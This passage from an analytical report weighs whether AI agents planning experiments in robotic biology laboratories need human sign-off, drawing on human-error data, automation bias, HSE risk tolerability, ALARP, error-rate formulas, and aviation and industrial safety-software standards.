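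A training course from Idaho National Laboratory gives typical probabilities of human error. In THERP, a routine, repetitive operation goes wrong between 3 and 10 times in 1,000. SPAR-H, a simpler method based on THERP, starts from 1 in 100 for a diagnosis, such as deciding whether a pump should run, and 1 in 1,000 for an action, such as setting a valve. The analyst then multiplies by factors for the conditions, such as 5 for a highly complex task, 10 for barely enough time, and 0.1 for extra time. A highly complex diagnosis made with barely enough time therefore has an error probability of 0.01 × 5 × 10, or 50 percent.

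Error rates for nuclear plant operators are in the same range. In simulator examinations studied for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, about 1.1 percent. According to the study, this rate may not apply directly to real accidents because people may behave differently in an examination.

The course also shows how easy these numbers are to misuse. One movement of a Mozart piano concerto has 3,996 keystrokes for the soloist. At THERP's rate for routine operations, a concert pianist would hit between 12 and 40 wrong notes, too many for a professional. The same rate gives 34 to 114 human errors over AutoDNA's 11,382 hardware operations. Practised people do much better than the general rate and correct many slips as they go, so this estimate is a misleading baseline that almost any working agent would beat.

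Estimates for a single task are rough too. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study of medication errors, cites a test of three such methods against known error rates. On average, 72 percent of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value, the test's standard for acceptable precision. The NRC has also noted that different methods often give different results. A human error probability of 1 in 1,000 is therefore best read as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

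Biology has even less data on human error. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) describe a risk assessment that their firm carried out for the US government on research that could make viruses more dangerous. They found only one source of human error rates measured directly in biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took the other rates from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Because so much data was missing, they could estimate the relative risk of different experiments but not the absolute risk. They still concluded that human error dominates the risk. In one scenario, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail.

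### What a second person adds

Sign-off is a second check on a plan. Human reliability analysis normally estimates the chance that an error gets past such a check by multiplying the chance of the original error by the chance that the checker misses it. ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, assumes that a check fails to correct an error one time in ten. On that assumption, sign-off would cut the number of errors that reach the robots by 90 percent.

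A check is less useful when the checker tends to fail in the same cases as the person being checked. SPAR-H divides this dependence into five levels. Suppose a planner makes an error in 1 plan in 100, and a reviewer working independently would also be wrong with probability *P* = 1 in 100.

| Dependence between planner and reviewer | Chance that the reviewer misses the error | Plans with an error that passes both |
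|---|---|---|
| None | *P* = 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*) / 20 = 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*) / 7 = 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *P*) / 2 = 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

A competent reviewer makes the process 100 times safer with no dependence, but only twice as safe with high dependence. Under high dependence, choosing a more careful reviewer barely helps, because the reviewer would still miss half the errors even if *P* fell to zero. Making the review independent would help more.

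Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before anyone gives them to a patient. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, summarizes a study in which Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses did the required double check more than 90 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of the checks were independent. The researchers found no significant link between mandatory double checks and medication errors, but errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it. Nurses who choose to double-check may be more careful in general, so this does not prove that voluntary checks work better. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that a signature means someone has looked.

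Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) lists several reasons these checks fail. The second person may defer to someone senior, assume the first person was careful, or be distracted. A checker who has seen the first answer also tends to look for reasons it is right. An independent checker works out the answer alone before comparing it with the first.

Ordinary sign-off on an agent's plan has the same weakness, because the reviewer reads a finished plan, often with a fluent explanation of why each step is safe. The review would be more independent if the scientist wrote down the biosafety level, the inactivation method and the order of the critical steps before seeing the agent's version. This takes longer, but it is only needed for steps where an error could be dangerous. Asking the same language model whether the plan is safe brings the review closer to complete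 dependence on that model.

### Reviewing a machine that is usually right

People often give too much weight to a machine's advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to point out an event that needed a response, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

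Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI system's errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20 percent of the time, and the most experienced 46 percent. A biosafety officer reviewing plans has more time than a radiologist reading scans, so could catch more errors. Nobody seems to have measured this, although the engineer who worked with AutoLabs did miss some errors.

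Rare errors are also harder to catch than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and stop looking sooner.

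If reviewers of experimental plans behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. The combined system would still get safer, but by less than the drop in the agent's own error rate. If 10 percent of plans contain an error and reviewers miss 16 percent of those, 1.6 plans in 100 would reach the robots with an error. If 1 percent contain an error and reviewers miss 30 percent of those, 0.3 in 100 would. A tenfold drop in the agent's error rate would therefore reduce the share of flawed plans reaching the robots about fivefold.

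The remaining errors may also be harder to see. As an agent improves, it is likely to stop making obvious mistakes, such as leaving out a reagent, but keep making plausible ones, such as choosing an inactivation method validated for a smaller volume. A reviewer who learned to trust the agent while its mistakes were obvious may not look for the plausible ones.

When dangerous errors are very rare, reviewers will rarely find one. The illustrative agent made one dangerous error in 4,800 runs, so a reviewer who caught 70 percent of such errors would catch one in about every 6,900 plans. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm each error would do. The laboratory could not learn its reviewers' catch rate from ordinary work, because it would see so few errors and would not know about the ones they missed.

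A laboratory could measure how often reviewers catch errors by secretly planting known errors among the real plans, with a block that stops any planted plan from reaching the robots. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the laboratory could expect sign-off to catch roughly 60 percent of errors. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, because they would see errors more often. The result would therefore probably overstate how well reviewers do once the planting stops.

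### Is it enough to match people?

The simplest case for unsupervised agents is that they only need to be as safe as the people they replace. Laboratories already let trained staff do much of their work without a second person approving each step, and society accepts the resulting accidents. If an agent makes dangerous errors no more often than staff do on the same work, replacing them does not add risk. Waiting for a near-perfect agent could cause harm, because people would keep doing work that an agent could already do more safely. Supporters of driverless cars have made a similar argument.

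Robots strengthen this argument by keeping people away from the hazard. In the Canadian data for 2016 to 2024, 63 percent of the affected people had inhaled the material and 13 percent had injured themselves with needles or other sharp objects. A robot in a sealed enclosure can drop a tube without anyone breathing in what was inside. But the robot and enclosure would provide the same protection if a person approved every plan, so this is a stronger reason to automate than to drop sign-off.

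Parity also requires a human error rate per run, which the available records do not provide. A laboratory could measure its own by giving its scientists and its agent the same requests, then asking biosafety specialists to mark the dangerous errors in each plan without knowing who wrote it. This would measure planning errors alone, whereas a national exposure rate also includes needlesticks that no reviewer could have prevented. The comparison should include the checks each normally gets, because an agent that matches an unchecked scientist may still be worse than a scientist whose colleague reads the plan.

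Even if agents made dangerous errors at the same rate per run as humans, they could cause more accidents because they can run far more experiments. A laboratory that did ten times as many runs at the human error rate should expect about ten times as many dangerous errors. The extra experiments would also bring more discoveries, but the cleaners, technicians and neighbors who bear the risk may see little of the benefit, and they have reason to care about the total number of accidents.

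Agents also make different errors from people. A technician would probably have questioned GPT-5's thousandfold unit error, although simple software can also catch an impossible volume. Agents, however, do not get tired or skip steps to go home early. Different errors are a problem mainly because laboratories designed their existing protections around human errors. For example, a warning label on a freezer does not help an agent that never sees it. Two planners with the same error rate could therefore cause different amounts of harm, so a laboratory should compare the errors that get past its protections in each severity class.

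A more serious difference is that many laboratories may use the same model. Imagine 1,000 laboratories that have one serious accident a year among them. Accidents caused by unrelated human mistakes would be spread out, and laboratories could learn from each one before the next. A single flaw in a shared model might cause no accidents for years and then dozens in a week, when an update or a newly popular type of experiment exposes it. The long-run average could be the same, but hospitals and public health agencies would find dozens of accidents in a week much harder to handle.

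Human errors can also cluster. Blacksell and colleagues describe an outbreak in which 109 people across 38 US states caught *Salmonella* linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. A developer can correct a model's flaw everywhere at once, which no one can do with a human habit. That ability is the best reply to the worry about shared flaws, but it depends on someone noticing the first accident and quickly telling everyone else. In Canada in 2024, the median exposure took five days to reach the national system. An agent that starts one run an hour would complete 120 more runs in that time, and 1,000 laboratories with one such agent each would complete 120,000. In 2017, Ritterson and Casagrande found that the United States had no comprehensive system for tracking laboratory accidents or near misses.

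People also notice hazards that no instruction mentions, such as a strange smell or a cracked tube, whereas AutoLabs often missed steps that nobody had written down. But people miss hazards too. Many of the Canadian exposures happened because staff opened cultures on an ordinary bench without knowing that they contained a dangerous pathogen. Cameras and sensors can do some of this monitoring without the lapses that boredom causes in people, but they detect only hazards that someone anticipated.

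A supervised trial lets a laboratory measure how much it depends on its staff's attention. The laboratory should record every time someone stops a run, moves a sample or corrects a setting for a reason not in the plan. If the intervention prevented a dangerous error, that error should count as the agent's, like the rescues at AutoDNA.

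## How does a tolerable level of harm become a maximum error rate?

Human accident records show how much harm people have put up with, whether or not anyone judged it acceptable, so they cannot settle how safe an agent must be. Regulators in other industries have had to judge what is acceptable, and they mostly use three criteria: a cap on the risk to each person, a requirement that a new system be at least as safe as the old one, and a requirement that accidents be rarer the more people they could harm. A laboratory can convert any of these into a maximum error rate.

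### Limits on the risk to one person

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. For workers, a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits of the work. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the wider good, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for either group. Between these boundaries, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, but only if the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

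The test for ALARP comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. ALARP can therefore require a measure that costs several times what it saves, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject.

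HSE first proposed the worker and public limits for nuclear power stations. The approach later spread to other major industrial risks in the UK, though not always with the same limits, according to a guide for the public on the website of ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a critical paper by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, notes that companies also use HSE's bands widely.

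One objection is that the upper limits are too loose to change much. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, and that was one of the most dangerous sectors. HSE accepts that its limits "rarely bite", so most of the pressure for safety comes from ALARP, which depends on judgment.

Critics in the nuclear industry think this judgment has become too cautious. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that companies and regulators concentrate on reducing local risks and often neglect cost, delay and national priorities. In response, the government promised an expert panel on how the industry interprets the framework, according to a statement to UK Parliament. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

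An average risk can also be low while some people face a much higher one. In the late 1990s the risk of death from domestic gas, averaged over everyone in Great Britain, was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action, because landlords who skipped safety checks put their tenants in much more danger than average. A laboratory should work out the risk to the cleaner who empties the waste bins, as well as the average over everyone in the building.

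### At least as safe as before

France requires automated road transport to be at least as safe overall, for passengers, staff and third parties, as the existing service or comparable systems. This principle, called GAME from the French for "overall at least equivalent", also applies to urban guided transport and minor railways in France. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) explains how a company can demonstrate equivalence for automated road transport. On European railways, comparison with an existing system is one of several accepted methods, according to Global Railway Review.

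In June 2026 a UN forum approved a similar rule for driverless cars worldwide, requiring an automated vehicle to match or exceed a competent human driver, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The draft wording was "competent and careful", according to Connected Automated Driving. That is a higher standard than the average driver, because crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or texting. The equivalent laboratory standard would compare the agent with a trained technician who follows the procedure, which would be stricter than comparing it with the accident record.

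Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that being "safer than a human driver" is not enough. A fair human baseline is hard to construct, and a fall in total harm can conceal a shift of risk onto vulnerable people. An automated driver with a good average record might also behave in ways that would be considered negligent in a person. All three problems could arise in a laboratory. For example, if robots halved exposures among scientists but doubled them among waste handlers, total exposures might fall even though waste handlers, who have the least say, would be less safe.

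The most immediate difficulty is the baseline, because laboratories do not know their own error rate per run. French law's fallback for systems with nothing comparable is a dedicated safety study. A laboratory that took this route would have to decide how much harm is tolerable in absolute terms, which comparing against a baseline was supposed to avoid.

### Fewer accidents where more people could die

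A limit on individual risk treats a thousand separate deaths in the same way as one accident that kills a thousand people. Many regulators want the second to be much rarer. They plot an F-N curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people, and require the curve to stay below a line. If *F*(*n*) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *n* or more people, the rule is

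*F*(*n*) ≤ *C* / *n*<sup>α</sup>

where *C* sets the height of the line and α its steepness. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that α = 1 is neutral about the size of an accident, since ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. With α = 2, they must be a hundred times rarer.

HSE's best-known limit of this kind is that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. For accidents killing 500 or more, the limit would be once in 50,000 years if α = 1 and once in 500,000 years if α = 2. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, used the neutral slope (α = 1) for chemical sites. The Netherlands uses limit lines for industrial hazards, and F-N charts are common in dam safety, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*.

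Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that these lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Suppose the line has *C* = 0.01 and α = 1. One site has only one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.2 in 10,000 years. The site fails because the line allows only one such accident in that time. Another site has accidents that kill 1, 10 and 100 people, with frequencies of 90, 9 and 0.9 in 10,000 years. It passes because it stays just below the line everywhere, even though its accidents would kill an average of 270 people in 10,000 years, compared with 120 at the first site. Evans and Verlander would instead minimize the average harm from accidents. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE also came to prefer the expected number of deaths, after researchers questioned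 giving extra weight to large accidents.

A laboratory should also be wary of borrowing HSE's figure, which HSE based on the risk at Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Ministers had judged that risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different hazards, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. An outbreak also differs from an explosion because an infection can spread to people who have never been near the laboratory.

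### The maximum error rate

Suppose a laboratory has decided how many harmful events of a certain kind it can tolerate each year, *T*. It carries out *R* runs a year, the agent makes a dangerous error in a proportion *p* of them, and each dangerous error has a chance *h* of causing the harm. The expected number of harmful events a year is *R* × *p* × *h*. This must not exceed *T*, so the maximum error rate is

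*p*<sub>max</sub> = *T* / (*R* × *h*)

Consider an invented cloud laboratory that makes 20,000 agent-planned runs a year and is willing to tolerate one serious staff exposure in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. Its ordinary safeguards, such as sealed enclosures and interlocks, stop 49 out of 50 dangerous errors before anyone is exposed, so *h* is 0.02. The maximum rate is

0.01 / (20,000 × 0.02) = 0.000025

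or 2.5 dangerous errors in 100,000 runs, which is one in 40,000. An agent that just met this limit would make a dangerous error about once every two years, and the safeguards would stop nearly all of them. The illustrative agent that made one dangerous error in 4,800 runs would miss the limit by a factor of eight. This laboratory could expect it to cause a serious exposure about every 12 years.

If the laboratory grew to 200,000 runs a year and tolerated the same amount of harm, the limit would become 2.5 in a million, ten times stricter. An agent that had only just qualified before the expansion would now cause an exposure every ten years, even though its error rate had not changed. Self-driving laboratories exist largely to do more experiments, so a limit per run needs recalculating whenever throughput rises. The managers could argue that ten times as much research justifies more risk,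 but they would then be raising *T* and should tell the people exposed to that risk.

A standard of one serious exposure per laboratory every 100 years would still allow about ten a year across 1,000 laboratories. A regulator might therefore start with a national total and divide it among the laboratories, which would give each a stricter limit.

To compare the cloud laboratory's choice of *T* with HSE's bands, suppose 20 people work within reach of an agent's errors and one serious exposure in 100 is fatal. Both figures are invented.

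| Standard | Serious exposures tolerated | Maximum rate of dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for workers, 1 death in 1,000 a year | 2 a year | 1 in 200 runs |
| The cloud laboratory's choice | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 40,000 runs |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level, 1 death in a million a year | 1 in 500 years | 1 in 200,000 runs |

The strictest standard here is 1,000 times as demanding as the loosest. Each worker in the cloud laboratory would have a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of dying because of an agent's error. That falls in HSE's middle band, so even after meeting the numerical limit, the laboratory would still have to look for reasonably practicable ways to reduce the risk.

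Requiring an agent only to match people's safety record could produce a much looser limit. US workers approved to handle the most dangerous pathogens had, by a rough estimate, one exposure in every 2,600 to 26,000 experiments. With the same safeguards, an agent could match that rate while making a dangerous error once in every 52 to 520 runs. The comparison is too favorable to the agent, because the workers' exposures led to medical follow-up but no illness in 2024, whereas the cloud laboratory's limit covers only serious exposures. Even so, it shows that an agent might not have to be very reliable to be "as safe as people" if the safeguards stop most of its errors from causing exposures.

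The formula's result is also only as accurate as the estimate of *h*. The cloud laboratory might have reached 1 in 50 by assuming that two safeguards each miss about one error in seven and fail independently. If they always failed together, one error in seven would get through and the limit would be seven times stricter. Joint failure is a particular danger when one of the safeguards is another AI agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied. Laboratories can plant errors to test reviewers and, if the materials are harmless, to measure *h* for the whole system.

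Each severity class needs its own *T* and *h*, and the agent has to meet all of the resulting limits. Better safeguards would lower *h* and so allow a higher error rate.

### When review is worth its cost

The maximum error rate does not show whether it is worth paying a person to read the plans. Suppose a review costs *K* and has a chance *c* of catching a dangerous error. If a dangerous error that reaches the robots causes an average loss of *L*, then review saves an average of *p* × *c* × *L* per run. Review pays for itself when

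*p* × *c* × *L* > *K*, or *p* > *K* / (*c* × *L*)

If a review costs $50, catches half of dangerous errors and prevents a $1 million loss each time it catches one, the threshold error rate is 50 / (0.5 × 1,000,000), or 1 in 10,000. Above that rate, review saves more than it costs.

The loss has to be averaged over all dangerous errors, including those that the safeguards would have stopped. Otherwise it is easy to overstate the value of review by counting the full cost of an accident for every error. In the cloud laboratory only one error in 50 causes an exposure, so an average loss of $1 million per error implies $50 million per exposure. That is high for one sick employee, but it could include a long closure, legal claims and a small chance of an outbreak. If an exposure cost only $1 million, the average loss per error would be $20,000, and review would be worth its cost only if the agent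 made a dangerous error more than once in 200 runs.

The simple cost rule can conflict with the limit on harm. If an agent makes one dangerous error in 20,000 runs, the cloud laboratory would drop review under the cost rule, but it could then expect one serious exposure in 50 years, twice the rate it tolerates. Review that caught half the errors would bring the laboratory back to its limit. A laboratory should therefore drop review only if the agent satisfies both the cost rule and the harm limit without it.

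ALARP would make the cost rule stricter by requiring review unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, uses a "disproportion factor" for this. A measure is not worth doing if its ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the factor. HSE has no fixed formula, but its rules of thumb are factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

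A factor of 3 lowers the threshold in the example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30,000, and a factor of 10 lowers it to 1 in 100,000. The cloud laboratory's maximum error rate, 1 in 40,000, is between the two. At that rate, reviewing every run would cost $1 million a year, four times the losses of about $250,000 it would prevent. The laboratory could argue for dropping review if only its workers were at risk, but probably not if the public faced a high risk.

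HSE also says cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument in an ALARP decision, and employers cannot use it to undermine established good practice. If sign-off is already good practice for a type of hazardous experiment, a laboratory that wanted to drop it would have to show its replacement was at least as effective. For a new technology without established practice of its own, HSE expects employers to follow existing good practice as far as they can and then consider what more they could do.

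The chance of catching an error, *c*, will probably also fall below one half as the agent improves, because people overlook rare errors more often than common ones. If *c* fell to one quarter, the simple threshold would rise to 1 in 5,000. Review would then be worth less partly because reviewers had become worse at catching errors, and the right response might be to improve the review.

### Where the calculations stop working

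Both calculations require someone to put a number on harm. Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. HSE used about £1 million per death prevented in 2001 and £1.65 million in 2008. It took the first figure from the appraisal of road schemes and stresses that this is not the value of a real person's life. It also considers higher values appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse. No comparable figure exists for a permanent disability that nobody can trace to its cause, or for a region's loss of trust in its hospitals after an outbreak. The cost rule is very sensitive to these choices. If the average loss were $1 billion instead of $1 million, the threshold would move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, so two people who agreed on everything about the agent could still disagree about whether to require review.

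Outbreaks create a further problem, because a very unlikely event can dominate the average loss. Suppose most dangerous errors cost about $1 million, but 1 in 10,000 of them starts an outbreak that costs $100 billion. The outbreaks add $10 million to the average loss, and review is worth its cost if the agent makes a dangerous error more than once in 110,000 runs. If only one error in a million starts an outbreak, they add $100,000 and the threshold is about 1 in 11,000. Nobody has data that could distinguish between these two cases, so a precise-looking threshold would depend almost entirely on a guess.

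When a hazard is too uncertain for ordinary risk assessment, HSE recommends working from credible scenarios, up to the worst possible case, and giving more weight to the consequences than to their likelihood. This avoids relying on a made-up probability, but HSE also reports the objection that decisions based on worst cases can be unrealistic, alarm people unnecessarily and cost too much for the benefit.

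Consent matters too. Technicians at least know they work with hazardous materials, and they are trained and paid. People who live next door, or whose children catch an infection that began in the laboratory, never agreed to the risk. HSE's upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and even that limit is meant for risks imposed in the wider interest of society, which a run for a private customer may not serve. The cost rule doesn't account for this difference, because it adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. The problem is worse if the laboratory counts only its own losses, because it could then save $50 by skipping a review while its neighbors bear most of the risk.

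### Should some work always need sign-off?

These problems are a reason to keep some experiments under human sign-off whatever the agent's measured error rate. HSE believes society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood". It considers a ban when it cannot find a control measure it trusts to work or cannot allay public concern. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure is very difficult to control. Such bans are rare, since most risks can be controlled.

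The practical case for banning unsupervised work with viruses that spread between people is that the required error rate may be too low for anyone to verify. Suppose the cloud laboratory worked with such a virus, and one serious exposure in 100 would start an outbreak. If the laboratory tolerated one outbreak in a million years, the agent could make a dangerous error at most once in 4 million runs, which would take the laboratory 200 years to complete. Even if an agent was good enough, its operators could not show it from their own records. A mistaken estimate could harm a great many people, and a ban does not require one to be made.

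The main reply is that a bar has drawbacks, some of which may be risks to health. HSE looks for these when it compares options, since banning one solvent, for example, may lead people to use a more hazardous one. If sign-off made robotic work too slow, scientists might go back to handling a pathogen themselves. Delays to research on vaccines or treatments could also lead to deaths, and customers might move their experiments to laboratories with weaker rules. In guidance on nuclear projects, the UK government tells regulators to treat time as a risk factor and to move ahead when more mitigation would bring only marginal benefit. An agent alone might also eventually make fewer dangerous errors than a scientist and a reviewer make together, in which case a permanent bar would keep the more dangerous way of working in place.

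This reply is strong against a ban on the experiments themselves, but much weaker against a narrow requirement for sign-off. If the requirement covered 1 percent of the cloud laboratory's runs, staff would need to do 200 reviews a year. These would cost $10,000 at $50 each, and $200,000 even at $1,000 each. Staff could schedule most of them in advance, so the delay need not be long. A requirement that covered every run with a living microbe would be much harder to defend, because it would include much routine work with harmless bacteria.

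A reviewer who catches half the errors only halves the risk, so human sign-off alone would not make the barred work safe. The laboratory would still need strong containment, and the review should be independent enough to catch more than half the errors.

Britain's rule on lead in pottery is a useful model for a narrow prohibition. It allows only glazes that are leadless or low in soluble lead, so manufacturers can keep making pottery with safer materials. A laboratory could similarly let an agent run experiments unsupervised with killed samples or harmless relatives of a dangerous virus, and require sign-off for the live virus. Someone would have to confirm independently that the sample was the safer one, because an agent that confuses two similar names could use the live virus without sign-off.

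## What do aviation and industrial safety rules demand of automatic systems?

Autopilots and emergency shutdown systems have acted for decades without anyone approving each action, so aviation and the chemical industry have set numerical limits on how often these systems may fail dangerously. Neither industry normally lets a manufacturer show that software meets those limits just by testing it and counting the failures.

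### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airplanes in the United States. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for large airplanes, grades failure conditions, such as the loss of all braking, by the severity of their effects and sets a maximum probability for each grade.

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour, roughly |
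|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries to passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | An overwhelmed crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100. A fleet of 5,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 67 years to fly a billion hours, so any given catastrophic failure should probably never happen to that type of airplane.

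The one-in-a-billion figure began as a rough estimate. In the 1960s, the British regulators who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the airplane's systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up the probability of every fault was impractical, so they assumed an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because airplanes designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

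A laboratory could divide its own limit in the same way. The hypothetical cloud laboratory can accept one dangerous error in 40,000 runs. If it listed 20 ways that an agent's error could expose someone, each would get a limit of one error in 800,000 runs, or one every 40 years.

A laboratory may be able to list the effects of an agent's mistakes, even though nobody could list every mistake. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The software may be complex, but every failure results in false alerts, misleading information or the loss of predictions. For a laboratory agent, the effects might include live material leaving containment or a sealed vial overheating, whatever the cause.

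Designers must make catastrophic failures improbable and, with narrow exceptions, ensure that no single failure can cause one. Engineers therefore look for shared causes that could defeat several protections at once, such as a leak that damages two neighboring systems. In a laboratory, the shared cause could be a database. If an agent records a live virus as killed, and the lock on the containment cabinet relies on the same record, that error defeats both the agent's own precautions and the lock.

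On Boeing's 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS could push the airplane's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and react within seconds. This design contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Congress later told the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance.

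The FAA counts a crew's response as a safeguard only if the task is realistic and needs no exceptional skill. It does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible. A laboratory that relies on a technician to stop a bad run should at least measure how long technicians take to notice one.

### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will wear out by running many valves. Software instead fails when it runs under conditions that its developers handled wrongly, and every copy fails in the same way. Testing every state of a complex system is usually impossible, so the FAA accepts evidence of how carefully developers specified, built and checked it. That work must be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe.

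DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software since 2011, applies this principle by sorting software into five levels. Software whose failure would not affect safety is Level E and has no objectives to meet, and the other four levels are stricter.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
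| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements, with no set coverage of the code |

For the Level A test, developers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program opens a hatch only if a tube is capped and the air pressure in the enclosure is below that of the room. The developers need one test in which both conditions hold and the hatch opens, one in which only the cap is missing, and one in which only the pressure is wrong. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

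Developers must also write down what the software should do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and control every change. At Level A, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

A software level in DO-178C describes the developers' work, and nobody can calculate from it how often the program will fail. DO-178C warns against treating a level as a failure rate, so an engineer calculating the risk to an airplane cannot enter "one in a billion" for a Level A program. Aircraft designers partly make up for the missing rate by containing software errors, for example with a backup that a different team built in a different way.

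A language model could meet some of these demands, because its operator can freeze one version, record every change and test the model against written requirements. The ordinary code around the model, such as the schema that checked GPT-5's plate designs at Ginkgo, could in principle meet all of the demands.

The model itself could not, because nobody can trace its behavior to requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes this as a general problem with machine learning, because people can't directly understand a trained model's design and its details don't correspond to particular functions. No identifiable part of a language model implements the rule "cool the rack before anyone reaches for it", so a reviewer can't inspect the rule's implementation.

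The software that runs a language model would easily pass the coverage tests. It performs much the same arithmetic on every prompt, so a handful of prompts might execute every statement in it. Passing would give almost no evidence about whether the model's next plan was safe.

Flight-critical software must also run deterministically, as Rabanser and colleagues note, whereas a language model can answer the same request differently each time. An operator can remove most of that variation, but a model that makes the same mistake every time is still unsafe.

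Aviation has a category for tools not approved to this standard. At a conference of regulators in September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) said that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should qualify at a level that matches the risk.

The same distinction applies to laboratory sign-off. An agent whose plans all get a full, independent review is like a tool that doesn't need to be qualified, but the agent has to qualify if that review is dropped. Ordinary sign-off may already fall short of a full, independent review, because it is rarely independent.

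### Keeping control and safety apart

Chemical plants rely less on a perfect main controller and more on safety functions, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, covers these functions, as does IEC 61511, the version for process industries such as refining. Engineers work out how much each function has to reduce the risk and assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

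| Level | Failure probability per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
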